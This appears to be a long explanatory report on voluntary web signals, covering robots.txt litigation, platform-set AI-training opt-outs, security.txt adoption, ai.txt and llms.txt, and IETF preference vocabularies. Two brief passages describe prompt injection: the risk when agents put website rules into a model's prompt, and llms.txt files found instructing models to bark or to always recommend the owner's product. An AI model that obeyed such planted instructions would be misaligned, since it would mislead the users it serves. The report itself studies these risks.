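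Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off a lawn. He wrote that a crawler can reach the content just by "impertinently disregarding the request" (quoted in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, Barry Sookman's blog, 2025). Stein therefore found that OpenAI had not circumvented anything. In *Opinion & Order* (2025), he also refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about how OpenAI and the industry understood robots.txt and about changes OpenAI had made to GPTBot.

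The judge's reading agrees with the robots.txt standard. It would also be odd if an owner could turn any polite notice into an access control by publishing it in the right format. But under this decision, a company can read a plain refusal and ignore it without violating this part of the law. The decision leaves open whether copying the articles infringed copyright, which Ziff Davis also alleges.

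Publishers do better under the DMCA if they use a real barrier. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep automated programs out of its search results, and Reddit sued the scraping company SerpApi for getting around it. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to use SearchGuard to protect Reddit's content, and held that a rightholder doesn't have to have approved the particular measure. A different court had dismissed Google's own DMCA claims against SerpApi because Google hadn't described the terms of its licences.

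Contract law looks no more promising for robots.txt. A contract requires agreement, and a company doesn't obviously agree to anything when its crawler downloads a public text file, especially if the crawler ignores the contents. Ziff Davis also claimed unjust enrichment, which means profiting unfairly at somebody else's expense and doesn't require a contract. The court dismissed that claim permanently because it protected essentially the same rights as copyright (Loeb & Loeb, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026). A contract claim over the copying of articles could meet the same objection.

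### Who sets the opt-outs?

The European rule assumes that a rightholder has decided to opt out. Marcin Lawenda, of the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center, tested this assumption in October 2026 by crawling every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists taken from recent Common Crawl archives. Of the 3,445,751 sites that answered, 45,837 published an opt-out from AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

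To find out who had set each signal, Lawenda compared the files with the templates of known website platforms and looked for identical files on several sites. Defaults set by a platform or hosting provider accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones, and 15% to 20% of those in the other three countries.

Most of the Czech and Slovak defaults come from one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops for merchants. It adds this line to a shop's robots.txt:

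```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The line uses Content Signals, a format that Cloudflare introduced in 2025, to allow search and refuse training. Merchants can change the line in their shop's settings, and roughly a third to two fifths of the shops don't carry it. The other vendors in the study show how much the default setting matters.

| Vendor | How the opt-out works | Share of the vendor's sites with the opt-out |
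|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

These vendors have different customers, so the table doesn't prove that the default caused the whole gap. Old copies of Shoptet shops are stronger evidence. Lawenda checked 25 shops, and on 23 the line appeared between mid-August and mid-September 2026. That many merchants can't have independently decided to refuse AI training in the same few weeks. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to that of the other countries.

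The true opt-out rates are probably higher than those measured from the lists, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and a site that blocks its crawler rarely gets onto a list made from its archives. Lawenda checked this with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. Of those that responded, 4.30% had opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. Defaults accounted for only 30% of the opt-outs in the sample, so they matter somewhat less than they appear to in the main figures, though still a great deal.

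### Is a default the rightholder's choice?

Article 4 refers to uses reserved by "their rightholders". If this requires the rightholder to have made the decision personally, an AI company could argue that Shoptet's line reserves nothing, because the merchant may never have seen the setting. Advertisers made a similar argument about Internet Explorer 10. A merchant might even want AI models to learn about the shop's products. The merchant also often isn't the rightholder. For example, a photograph of a coffee machine on a shop's page may belong to the manufacturer.

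There are good arguments for treating the platform's setting as the merchant's own opt-out. The merchant chose the platform, the platform documents the setting, and any merchant who objects can change it. People routinely leave legal matters to a business they have hired. If every opt-out needed proof of a personal decision, an AI company could question any line in any robots.txt file, and small owners would have no practical way to answer.

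Lawenda considers the question legally open. The closest authority is the Hamburg appeal ruling in Kneschke's case, which treated the picture agency's reservation as the photographer's own because the agency held a licence under a contract with him. Shoptet's position is weaker because a photographer engages an agency to decide who may use the pictures and on what terms, while a merchant pays Shoptet to run a shop. A court could still find that the merchant had accepted the setting along with the rest of the service.

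The answer would affect many more sites than the dispute over prose. Lawenda estimates that opt-outs in terms of use appear on less than 0.1% of sites in each of the five countries. An AI company that wanted to disregard defaults could identify them by matching files against known templates, as Lawenda did. But it would also discard the reservations of merchants who had seen the setting and were happy with it, just as Apache's change discarded the signals of Internet Explorer 10 users who meant them.

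A platform could avoid the problem by asking its customers whether they want to opt out. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, which leaves a record of an explicit decision. Shoptet could ask merchants the same question when they open a shop. Fewer merchants would probably have an opt-out than under the present default, but an AI company would find it much harder to argue that the merchants hadn't chosen it.

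## Why is security.txt still rare, when nobody loses by it?

A security.txt file lists whom to contact about a security hole in a website. The site's owner wants to hear about holes before criminals find them, and a researcher who has found one wants to reach somebody who can fix it. Advertisers lost data by honouring Do Not Track, and a company with an honest P3P policy could have its cookies blocked, but neither owners nor researchers give up anything comparable by using security.txt. Yet only about 1.2% of popular sites had the file in June 2026, so shared interests are not enough to make a voluntary signal succeed.

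### What the file contains

A researcher who finds no published contact has to guess one, and the guess often fails. Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, describe writing in 2023 to the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index. When they could find no address for a company's security team, they tried "security@" followed by the company's domain, and 12 of 26 such messages bounced.

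The recipe site's owner could spare researchers the guessing with this file at /.well-known/security.txt:

```
Contact: mailto:security@example.com
Contact: https://example.com/report-a-hole
Expires: 2027-06-30T12:00:00Z
Canonical: https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt
```

The format requires only two fields, Contact and Expires. Contact gives an email address, telephone number or web page for reports, so that they don't get lost in a general inbox. If there are several, the owner lists the preferred one first. Expires gives the date after which researchers should no longer trust the file. Foudil and Shafranovich warn that having no file may be better than having an outdated one, because a report sent to an old address can reveal the vulnerability to a stranger.

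The owner can also sign the file with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. If an intruder changes the Contact line to collect the reports, the signature no longer matches. But the intruder could sign the altered file with a new key and link to that key, so the signature only helps researchers who already have the right key from another source. The Canonical line gives the file's proper address, so nobody can pass off a signed copy on another site as genuine.

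### How many sites have one

*Who You Gonna Call?* (Poteat and Li, 2021) checked the 100,000 most popular sites for security.txt files weekly for most of a 15-month period. *Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files And their Applications to Vulnerability Notification* (Findlay and Abdou) searched a million sites. The website-monitoring company URIports has counted the files twice, in *Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes* and *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025). The latest figure comes from *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026).

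| Count | Date | Sites | Share with a file | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poteat and Li | January 2020 to April 2021 | Top 100,000 | About 1% | Any text file that resembled the format |
| Findlay and Abdou | December 2021 | Top million | 0.49% | Files valid under any draft of the standard |
| URIports | April 2024 | Top million | 0.7% | Any file; 19% of them met the standard |
| URIports | 2025 | Top million | 1.25% | Any file; 44% of them met the standard |
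| Helme | June 2026 | 819,002 sites in the top million that responded | 1.2% | "Valid" files, without a definition |

The difference comes partly from sample size, since popular sites are more likely to have a file. Poteat and Li found one on 11% to 16% of the top 100 sites but on only 3% to 4% of the top 10,000. Findlay and Abdou found one on 1.6% of the top 100,000, more than three times their figure for the whole million.

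The counts also differ on growth. URIports found nearly twice as many files in 2025 as in 2024, and the number that met the standard rose from about 1,300 to 5,500. Helme found 9,927 valid files, only about 10% more than in June 2022. That implies roughly 9,000 valid files in 2022, more than URIports found of any kind in 2024, so the two must be counting differently. One hosting company adding a correct file to thousands of customers' sites could explain URIports' jump, though URIports doesn't give a cause. The counts are better evidence for a share of around 1% than for any particular growth rate.

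### The work behind the file

An owner can write the file in a few minutes, but somebody then has to deal with the reports. Only eight companies, all large, answered Neef and colleagues. They complained of staff costs, a shortage of qualified people and confusion over which department was responsible. One had a budget of more than €1 million for handling reports. The recipe site would need far less, but its owner may have no security staff, and so nobody to name in the file.

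The benefit is also easy to overlook. An owner without a file never learns about the reports that researchers gave up trying to send.

Publishing an address attracts unwanted mail too. Foudil and Shafranovich expected spam and reports from automatic scans, unchecked by any person. They also warned that some researchers might take the file as permission to test the site, which it isn't. Poteat and Li found that 5.2% of the sites that had ever published a file later removed it while staying online. They suggest spam or poor reports as the reason, but they didn't ask the owners. Several owners had written their address as "security [at] example dot org", which hides it from spammers' programs but also from software that sends genuine reports.

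In 2023, four of the five DAX companies that gave Neef and colleagues a figure said that at least 60% of the reports they received were valid. The fifth said 20% to 40%. Since then, language models have made it almost effortless to write a convincing report about a security hole that doesn't exist. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, ended the project's cash rewards for reports. He wanted to remove the incentive to send badly researched ones, whether or not AI had written them. A security.txt file doesn't have to offer money, so an ordinary site probably attracts fewer such reports than curl did. But AI also finds real holes, and an owner who removes the file to avoid bad reports will miss some valid ones.

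### Platforms that publish it for their customers

In *Security.txt*, the company Dataprovider.com reports finding the file on 209,000 of 38.7 million business and e-commerce sites, or 0.5%. The share was 7% in the Czech Republic and 5% in Slovakia. The likely cause is Shoptet, the shop platform whose default setting also produced most of the Czech opt-outs from AI training. Poteat and Li found that one of the largest groups of identical files belonged to Shoptet's shops. Among sites whose file stated a preferred language, 39% listed Czech, but so many of these sites used identical files that Czech appeared in only 1% of the distinct files. Dataprovider.com doesn't explain the Czech and Slovak figures, so the link to Shoptet is an inference.

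Findlay and Abdou also found what looked like default files from the shop platforms Shopify and Salla and from Moodle, a program that schools use for online courses. *The Swiss security.txt Landscape* (daniiiol, 2026) counted files for 880 of 2,110 Swiss municipalities. The companies that run the municipalities' websites had supplied most of these files.

A default can spread a signal much further than this. Helme found the Report-To header, which gives browsers an address for error reports, on 289,021 sites, 29 times as many as had a security.txt file. About 97% of these headers pointed to Cloudflare, which adds them to its customers' sites automatically. Cloudflare can do this because its own computers receive the reports, but a report of a security hole has to reach a person who can repair that particular site. A platform that lists its own address can fix holes in its own software, but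 it has to pass on reports about anything the customer has added.

### What government rules did

In September 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) ordered civilian federal agencies to publish a policy on how outsiders can report security holes. Accounts differ on whether the order also required security.txt. ASIS International's *OMB Instructs U.S. Agencies To Implement VDPs* lists the file as a requirement, whereas Poteat and Li describe it as recommended.

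Dutch public bodies have had to apply security.txt since 25 May 2023 under a "comply or explain" policy, according to *security.txt mandatory for Dutch government* (2023) from the Netherlands Standardisation Forum (Forum Standaardisatie). The Forum had already begun measuring adoption, and its *Oplegnotitie open standaarden, adoptie* (2024) gives the share of government domains with a valid file.

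| Level of government | January 2023 | July 2023 | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 31% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| Municipalities | 8% | 27% | 60% | 54% |
| Joint bodies run by several authorities | 8% | 13% | 18% | 22% |
| All, including provinces and water boards | 24% | 37% | 47% | 50% |

The rule very probably made a large difference. The municipalities went from 8% to 60% in about a year, while Helme's count for the whole web grew by only a tenth in four years. Some of this rise might have happened without the rule, because a Dutch campaign had been urging businesses to publish the file since October 2022. Half of the domains still had no valid file 15 months after the rule took effect.

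Large German companies adopted security.txt faster, though no rule required the file itself. Neef and colleagues found it at 10 of the 40 DAX companies in 2023 and at 35 in January 2025. Two companies mentioned legal compliance as a reason for accepting vulnerability reports from outsiders. One had put up the file as a quick first step towards complying with two EU laws, the NIS2 directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, while still working out how to handle reports. The researchers admit that their own letters may have prompted some of the other companies to add the file.

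According to DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Its security requirements follow in December 2027. The Act has not yet had much visible effect on smaller firms. Fame Systems' *Only 1.8 Percent* (2026) reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found security.txt on 1.8% of German websites.

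### How an honest file goes wrong

Website owners have little reason to lie in a security.txt file, since no browser treats a site better for having a false one, as Internet Explorer did with false P3P policies. Yet most of the files URIports found in 2025 broke the standard, as 45% had no expiry date and another 13% had expired. Poteat and Li had earlier found an expiry date on only 1.7% of sites, but early drafts of the standard had made it optional.

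Mistakes in the contact details do more harm. Findlay and Abdou found 900 files without a contact, though some of these may have been unrelated text files. Another 56 gave the address security@example.com, which their owners had copied unchanged from the sample on the format's website. Amazon's file included a web address without "Contact:" or any other label before it. A person could follow the link, but a program that applied the standard would reject the file.

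Keeping the expiry date current is a chore. The share of Dutch municipalities with a valid file fell from 60% to 54% in 2024, largely because files had expired. Each municipality has to renew its own file, while central government bodies can point to one that the national cybersecurity centre maintains. The addresses in many of the expired files may still have worked. Some owners avoid the chore by choosing a date decades away, but then the file will still look current if the address stops working. In May 2025 the file of the BSI, which recommends security.txt to German companies, was due to expire in 2099.

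None of these surveys tested the addresses by sending messages to them, so the share of files that would get a report to the right person is unknown.

### Does the file get holes fixed sooner?

Telling site owners about a security hole makes them more likely to fix it. In the experiment described in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), about half of the owners who received a message fixed all the problems on their site within a month, compared with 4.3% of those who received none. The experiment did not test security.txt, which could help only by getting more messages to the right person.

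It probably does that, at least for sites that keep the file up to date. The usual alternative is to look up an address for complaints in public registration records. Findlay and Abdou found 2,477 such addresses for sites that had a security.txt file, and none matched the contact in the file. Some organisations already use the files systematically. The Digital Trust Center, a Dutch body that warns businesses about serious cyber threats, uses them to find whom to notify.

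But a report that arrives can still go unanswered. Researchers at the University of Twente followed up on reports of security holes sent to 89 Dutch municipalities, and 44 did not respond within 90 days, according to HITB's *Many Dutch municipalities do not yet respond adequately to security vulnerabilities*.

No published study seems to have measured whether sites with a security.txt file fix security holes faster because of it. Comparing sites with and without the file would be misleading, because organisations that publish one tend to be larger and probably have more security staff. A fairer test would be to choose sites that all have the file and the same hole, and report the hole to half of them through the listed contact and to the rest through an address found some other way.

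## Have ai.txt and the other files for AI changed anything?

The files designed for AI since 2023 have changed very little. Few sites publish ai.txt, and no major AI company has promised to follow it. Many more sites publish llms.txt, but AI programs seldom open it. Proposals that add lines to robots.txt have got further, because most sites already have that file and crawlers already fetch it. In October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to support one of these proposals.

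### One name, four formats

At least four formats share the name ai.txt. Spawning's version, from 2023, lets site owners allow or refuse text and data mining by file type, such as images. Guardian News & Media, which publishes the *Guardian*, objected to this in its *Draft Paper on an AI.txt Protocol*, written for an IETF workshop in 2024. The licences for the photographs on its site vary, so it could not use one rule for all images. It proposed a new file with the same syntax as robots.txt, in which "Disallow: /" would refuse AI without affecting search engines.

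The *ai.txt* format proposed by Song, Zhu and colleagues (2025) goes much further. An owner can write rules for a single paragraph or image, and can forbid any of 14 actions, including Train, Summarize, Translate and Rephrase. An owner can also allow an action and attach an instruction in plain English, such as to keep the first line of each paragraph in a summary. Cardillo's draft of June 2026 applies to whole pages and folders, but adds licence terms, speed limits for each crawler and a demand for audit receipts. Cardillo describes the file as advisory and tells site owners to enforce their policies by other means.

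Suppose that the recipe site's owner wants to keep AI companies from training on one page, the Christmas cake recipe. In Cardillo's format, the owner writes:

```
Site-Name: Example Recipes
Site-URL: https://example.com
Training: conditional
Training-Allow: /*
Training-Deny: /cakes/christmas
```

In the format of Song and colleagues, the same rule is:

```
User-agent: *
  Path: /cakes/christmas html
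    Element: *
      Disallow: Train
```

A program written for one format would find no rule it recognised in the other. In Cardillo's format, a missing Training line means the owner has refused training, whereas in the *Guardian*'s version, as in robots.txt, AI companies may use any page that no rule mentions.

Song and colleagues suggest that an agent's developer can apply their rules either by writing code that blocks forbidden actions or by putting the rules in the language model's prompt and relying on the model to follow them. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, committed few violations with the prompt method, but they give no figures and say that hostile instructions still need testing. Those tests matter because an agent that puts a website's guidance in its prompt gives an attacker an easy way to attempt prompt injection.

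Originality.ai, which monitors more than 3 million websites, found ai.txt on 4 of them in June 2025 and on 397 in May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). In *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues surveyed about 4 million domains and found that technology sites were especially likely to adopt files of this kind. They also found few conflicts between a site's ai.txt and its robots.txt. This consistency makes the instructions less confusing, but an ai.txt file that only repeats robots.txt gives the operator of a crawler that ignores robots.txt no new reason to comply.

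### A reading list for language models

The data scientist Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt in September 2024. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and much of a typical web page is menus and code. Howard therefore suggested that sites offer models a short guide to their most important pages:

```
# Example Recipes
> Tested recipes for home bakers.

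## Cakes
- [Christmas cake](https://example.com/cakes/christmas): keeps for three months
```

This file is a site's description of itself and forbids nothing. Both sides could gain from it, since the owner wants models to find the right pages and the model's developer wants to process less text.

Some site owners have mistaken llms.txt for a second robots.txt. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files, and 6.6% contained policy language that the format doesn't provide for, such as rate limits and copyright notices. In 32 files, the owner had refused access to CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl could check robots.txt for 31 of these sites, and none blocked CCBot there. These owners may well have believed they had opted out, but CCBot takes its rules only from robots.txt.

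### How many sites publish llms.txt?

Estimates of the share of sites that have the file range from under 0.005% (Sistrix) to 28% (Ahrefs). Both companies sell tools for search marketing. Estimates from the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, and ProGEO.ai, which looked at the Fortune 500 (a list of large American companies), fall in between.

| Source | Sites | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|
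| Sistrix | All websites | Under 0.005% |
| Originality.ai, May 2026 | More than 3 million monitored sites | About 1.2% (36,120 sites) |
| Web Almanac, 2025 | The survey's own sample | About 2% |
| ProGEO.ai, March 2026 | Fortune 500 companies | 7.4% |
| Common Crawl, July 2026 | Random sample of hosts it had recently fetched | 11.7% |
| Ahrefs, published June 2026 | 137,210 domains | 28% |

These samples differ in ways that affect the result. Common Crawl tried only hosts that had recently responded to it successfully, which leaves out dead sites and many of those that block it. Ahrefs had server logs for the domains in its sample, so their owners are probably more interested in search rankings than most. It treats its 28% as an upper bound. Sistrix's "all websites" presumably includes a great many unmaintained ones.

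Estimates of how many sites have llms.txt also depend on what counts as a file. In Common Crawl's sample, 22.3% of requests for llms.txt got a reply with the success code 200, but almost half of those replies weren't plain text. Many sites return an ordinary web page for any address they don't recognise, and others sent their robots.txt file. Counting every successful reply would have nearly doubled the estimate.

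Timing also matters because the format has grown quickly. Originality.ai's count in June 2025 was 4,088, about a ninth of its count eleven months later. Much of this growth probably has little to do with decisions by individual site owners. At least two thirds of the files Common Crawl collected came from templates, and the website builder Wix alone had produced 41% of them. A sample with many Wix sites will therefore show high adoption. These factors don't fully explain Sistrix's figure, which is far below even Originality.ai's June 2025 count, unless Sistrix made its estimate soon after Howard proposed the format.

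### Who reads it?

Ahrefs found that 97% of the llms.txt files on its domains received no requests in May 2026. Tools that check sites for search marketers made 21.7% of the requests to the other files. GPTBot made 4.5%, ClaudeBot made 0.8%, and bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions made 1.1% combined. A fetcher posing as a browser could be missing from these AI bot shares, but the 97% figure accounts for requests from any visitor.

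The 97% counts every file equally, but many of the files are on sites that hardly anyone visits. Common Crawl found 14,711 that contained only GoDaddy's advertisements for unused domain names. A file that guides coding assistants through a popular company's technical manuals may get many requests and still count as only one file. Originality.ai thinks this kind of documentation is the format's best use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish llms.txt for their own developer documentation, but they direct site owners to robots.txt for controlling crawlers. Google also says llms.txt has no effect on a site's search ranking.

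Few people have tried to exploit the file so far. Common Crawl found four genuine prompt injections, one of which told the model to bark like a dog. All four seem to have been jokes or security research. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as always to recommend the owner's product. The numbers may be low because few AI programs read the file, and they could rise if agents began to use it routinely.

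### Why Content Signals spread faster

Cloudflare put its new Content Signals in robots.txt instead of a new file. The Content-Signal line that Shoptet adds to its shops' files uses two of them, "search" and "ai-train". A third, "ai-input", covers giving a page to a model that is answering a question. According to Cardillo, Content Signals were on millions of domains by June 2026.

AI signals added to robots.txt had a large advantage because the file was already in wide use. In July 2025, Calvano found a robots.txt file with at least one rule on 94% of 12 million websites. Crawlers that respect the file already download it, so they can read a new line without making an extra request. Cloudflare also manages robots.txt for many customers and can add the line for them. Thunderbit's *How robots.txt Became the Web's Policy Mess* (2026) lists "Cloudflare-injected policy vocabulary" among the things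 that now fill these files.

But the number of domains is weak evidence of what owners want or what crawlers do. Few of the Cloudflare sites in Lawenda's study used Cloudflare's managed file to opt out of training. And a crawler whose developer doesn't know about Content Signals will download the line and skip it.

### The IETF tries to agree on a vocabulary

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences (AIPREF), to write a common standard. One of its drafts defines the uses that an owner can allow or refuse. The other, by Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, says where to put the answer. It can go in a header sent with each page or in robots.txt:

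```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Here the owner lets all crawlers fetch the whole site but asks them not to train on the content. Cloudflare's equivalent signal is "ai-train=no", with the words in the other order, so software written for one won't recognise the other. A new Content-Usage line applies only to pages fetched after the crawler reads the new file, so it doesn't cover copies a company has already collected.

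The group planned to finish by September 2025. That month it issued a last call, the final request for comments before a draft moves forward, and several participants raised fundamental objections. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes the most important objection, that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout, even to produce an ordinary list of links, so a site owner who refused "AI" might also be refusing search. By November, the group was "back to square one", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025).

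The hardest disagreement was over inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers. Positions on whether to include a broad category for it were already irreconcilable in the summer of 2025, according to Open Future (2026), a policy organisation whose Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary. After the failed last call, the group tried a category for "AI output" instead. Slides from the IETF's November meeting list some of the difficulties, such as not knowing whether "output" meant only what a person sees and having no test for whether a company had complied. By March 2026 that proposal had failed too, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), and the editors cut the draft back to a minimum.

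| Date | Uses that an owner could refuse |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Producing foundation models, AI output, search |
| March 2026 | AI output and search removed |
| August 2026 | AI training, search |
| September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search |

The participants wanted different things. Some feared that search engines would index only sites that consented to AI training, so they wanted a way to allow search but refuse training. Keller argued for a broad category that matched text and data mining in EU law, to benefit European copyright holders, according to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025). Microsoft proposed limits on display, such as showing no more than 100 characters of a page. W3C's *Notes, September 30th, 2025* (2025) records support for that idea in a separate group. That group has its own opt-out format, the TDM Reservation Protocol, and was considering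 whether to develop further signals without the IETF.

Others thought the whole project was dangerous. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) sets out the objections of EFF, which had campaigned for Do Not Track. It calls automated access to public information a central benefit of an open internet, because people depend on it to find, preserve and analyse what is online. A draft about end users, submitted to the IETF, warns that preference signals could discourage lawful uses by researchers, teachers and people with disabilities. This is a reasonable worry where companies or courts treat a preference as a prohibition. However, the vocabulary draft states that recipients may choose whether to follow a preference, and that preferences don't override exceptions to copyright.

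In August 2026, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) reduced the list to training and search. A month later, it restored a category for AI use, which covers content given to a model that generates text or images, unless the user provided the content directly. The group hasn't settled whether a user who pastes in a web address has "directly" provided the page. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on much the same question, whether robots.txt applies to user-initiated fetchers. The September version was still current after the IETF's November 2026 meeting and still carried a notice that nothing in it reflects consensus. The group's second deadline, August 2026, had passed.

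### Four companies choose a simpler signal

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a format that the working group hadn't adopted or even discussed. The format, described in Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses the existing syntax of robots.txt. The site owner writes an ordinary group of rules, but puts a shared token for AI training in the User-agent line instead of a crawler's name. The rules beneath it then apply to training by every company that supports the token. Google-Extended already works like this for Google alone. The *Guardian* had complained in its paper that such names forced owners to list every AI company separately, and a shared token removes most of that work.

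Kelley works for Anthropic, and the draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks the draft may still become the standard in practice, because the largest search and AI companies have all committed to supporting it by 2027. Many existing crawlers could read it immediately, unlike the Content-Usage line.

The companies won't all apply the token in the same way. Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026) reports that Google's version will also cover grounding, in which the chatbot Gemini bases an answer on web pages. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* mentions only training, calls the effort voluntary and says the company's existing crawler controls will stay in force. Microsoft is withdrawing its older opt-out, the page tags NoArchive and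 NoCache. Site owners who rely on these tags will lose their protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the token, and some probably won't hear about the change in time.

Cooper's main criticism is that the token covers too little. It has no equivalent for search, although Google and Microsoft together control almost the entire web search market and could have made it easy to declare "search yes, training no". Meanwhile, the industry has shifted its attention from training to inference, where AIPREF has made the least progress.

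### Would a more expressive file help?

More expressive files do solve a problem for owners. With plain robots.txt, an owner who doesn't want a page used for training often has to ban the crawler altogether, which may reduce the site's traffic. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. An earlier version of the study put the loss at 23%, so its size is uncertain. If the loss is real, publishers would benefit from a signal that refused only training. A clear signal also helps a company that is willing to comply but doesn't know what an owner wants.

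More detailed rules don't stop a company that understands a request and chooses to ignore it. Bytespider kept crawling after reading a total ban in robots.txt, and a ban on summarising one paragraph would be no more effective. Detailed rules also take more work to obey. To follow the format of Song and colleagues, a company would have to record which of 14 actions each paragraph's owner had forbidden and carry that record through every later stage of processing. The owner couldn't tell whether the company had done this.

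The *Guardian*'s publisher proposed a new file in 2024. But it warned that AI companies were unlikely to comply unless the law required them to disclose their training data and punished those that didn't, for example by excluding them from government contracts.

The October announcement fits that view. After nearly two years of argument over finer categories, the big companies accepted a signal with one category and no new syntax. This may be partly because being refused content for training now hurts them less than being refused it for inference would, though none of them has said so. The token also makes the least difference where compliance is worst. GPTBot and ClaudeBot already obeyed total bans, so the token will mainly make it easier for site owners to refuse companies that already honoured refusals. ByteDance, which runs Bytespider, was not among the four companies that accepted the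 signal.

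## What separates the signals that work from those that fail?

A voluntary signal tends to work when anyone who ignored it or lied in it would lose more than they gained. They may lose a useful relationship with the other party, pay a fine, or lose the business of a powerful company that checks the signal and turns away offenders. A small model compares these losses on one scale.

### When honouring a request pays

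The recipient of a request will honour it if

c ≤ b + p·L

Here c is what the recipient loses by honouring the request, and b is the benefit of staying on good terms with the sender. The variable p is the chance that someone catches the recipient ignoring the request, and L is what it would then lose.

A hypothetical AI company wants to train a model on a newspaper's archive, but the newspaper's robots.txt disallows the company's crawler. If the company obeys, it must buy similar text elsewhere for $50,000. Good relations with the newspaper are worth $10,000 to it. If someone catches it disobeying, it will lose $600,000 in legal fees and cancelled contracts.

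| Chance of being caught | b + p·L | Cost of obeying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,000 + $12,000 = $22,000 | $50,000 | Ignore the file |
| 10% | $10,000 + $60,000 = $70,000 | $50,000 | Obey the file |

The decision changes at a chance of about 6.7%. If the chance stayed at 2%, the loss would have to rise to $2 million to change it. If nobody could detect the disobedience, no penalty would be large enough. A site owner who lets a crawler in for search but asks its operator not to train on the pages is close to that position.

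The cost c also depends on how many people make the request, which is why advertisers cared so much about how many people they expected to use Do Not Track.

A self-description works only if the sender tells the truth. Senders do so when the gain from lying is no more than the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm exposure would do to them. A company that sent a false P3P policy got its cookie accepted and ran almost no risk. The owner of a security.txt file gains nothing by lying, so they have no reason to lie even if nobody checks.

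The model covers only decisions, but many failures happen without anyone making one, such as when a crawler never fetches robots.txt or a municipality forgets to renew its security.txt file. Some developers also obey signals simply because they think they should.

### What a costless statement can tell anyone

Publishing any of the five signals takes almost no money or effort, and economists have studied when to believe such messages. They call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, commits the sender to nothing and can't be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), showed that cheap talk can carry information, but less as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge.

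Suppose a shop's care with customer data is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the shop knows it. A visitor wants to trust the shop as much as it deserves, while the shop wants 0.1 more trust than that. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the trust it wants and the trust the visitor gives. If visitors believed the exact figures that shops reported, every shop would exaggerate, so visitors can't believe them.

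The shop can credibly convey only whether its figure is below or above 0.3. A visitor who hears "below" assumes the average of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "above" assumes 0.65. A shop at exactly 0.3 would like the visitor's trust to be 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Shops with lower figures do better by saying "below", and those with higher figures by saying "above". If the shop wanted 0.25 more trust than it deserved, the visitor could learn nothing from what it said.

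A costly signal can be convincing even when interests conflict, as long as it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it signals. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence argued that a degree can show an employer that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to get one. None of the five signals meets this condition, because a dishonest site can publish a text file as easily as an honest one. A security.txt file that promised cash for every security hole would come closer, because the owner of a badly built site would pay out more.

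When recipients can check what a sender discloses, the sender can stay silent but can't lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that silence then becomes informative. The best senders publish, so recipients think less of those that don't. This gives the next best a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst are silent. This happens only if recipients hold silence against the sender, and nobody does that when a site has no security.txt file.

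P3P, security.txt, robots.txt, Do Not Track and ai.txt are all cheap talk, but they differ in how much reason a recipient has to doubt them. P3P was used between parties whose interests conflicted. Security.txt is used between parties who want the same thing, and a researcher can partly verify it by writing to the address. Robots.txt, Do Not Track and ai.txt express the sender's own wishes, which senders seldom have reason to misstate. A recipient can believe these requests completely and still ignore them, so belief isn't the main obstacle.

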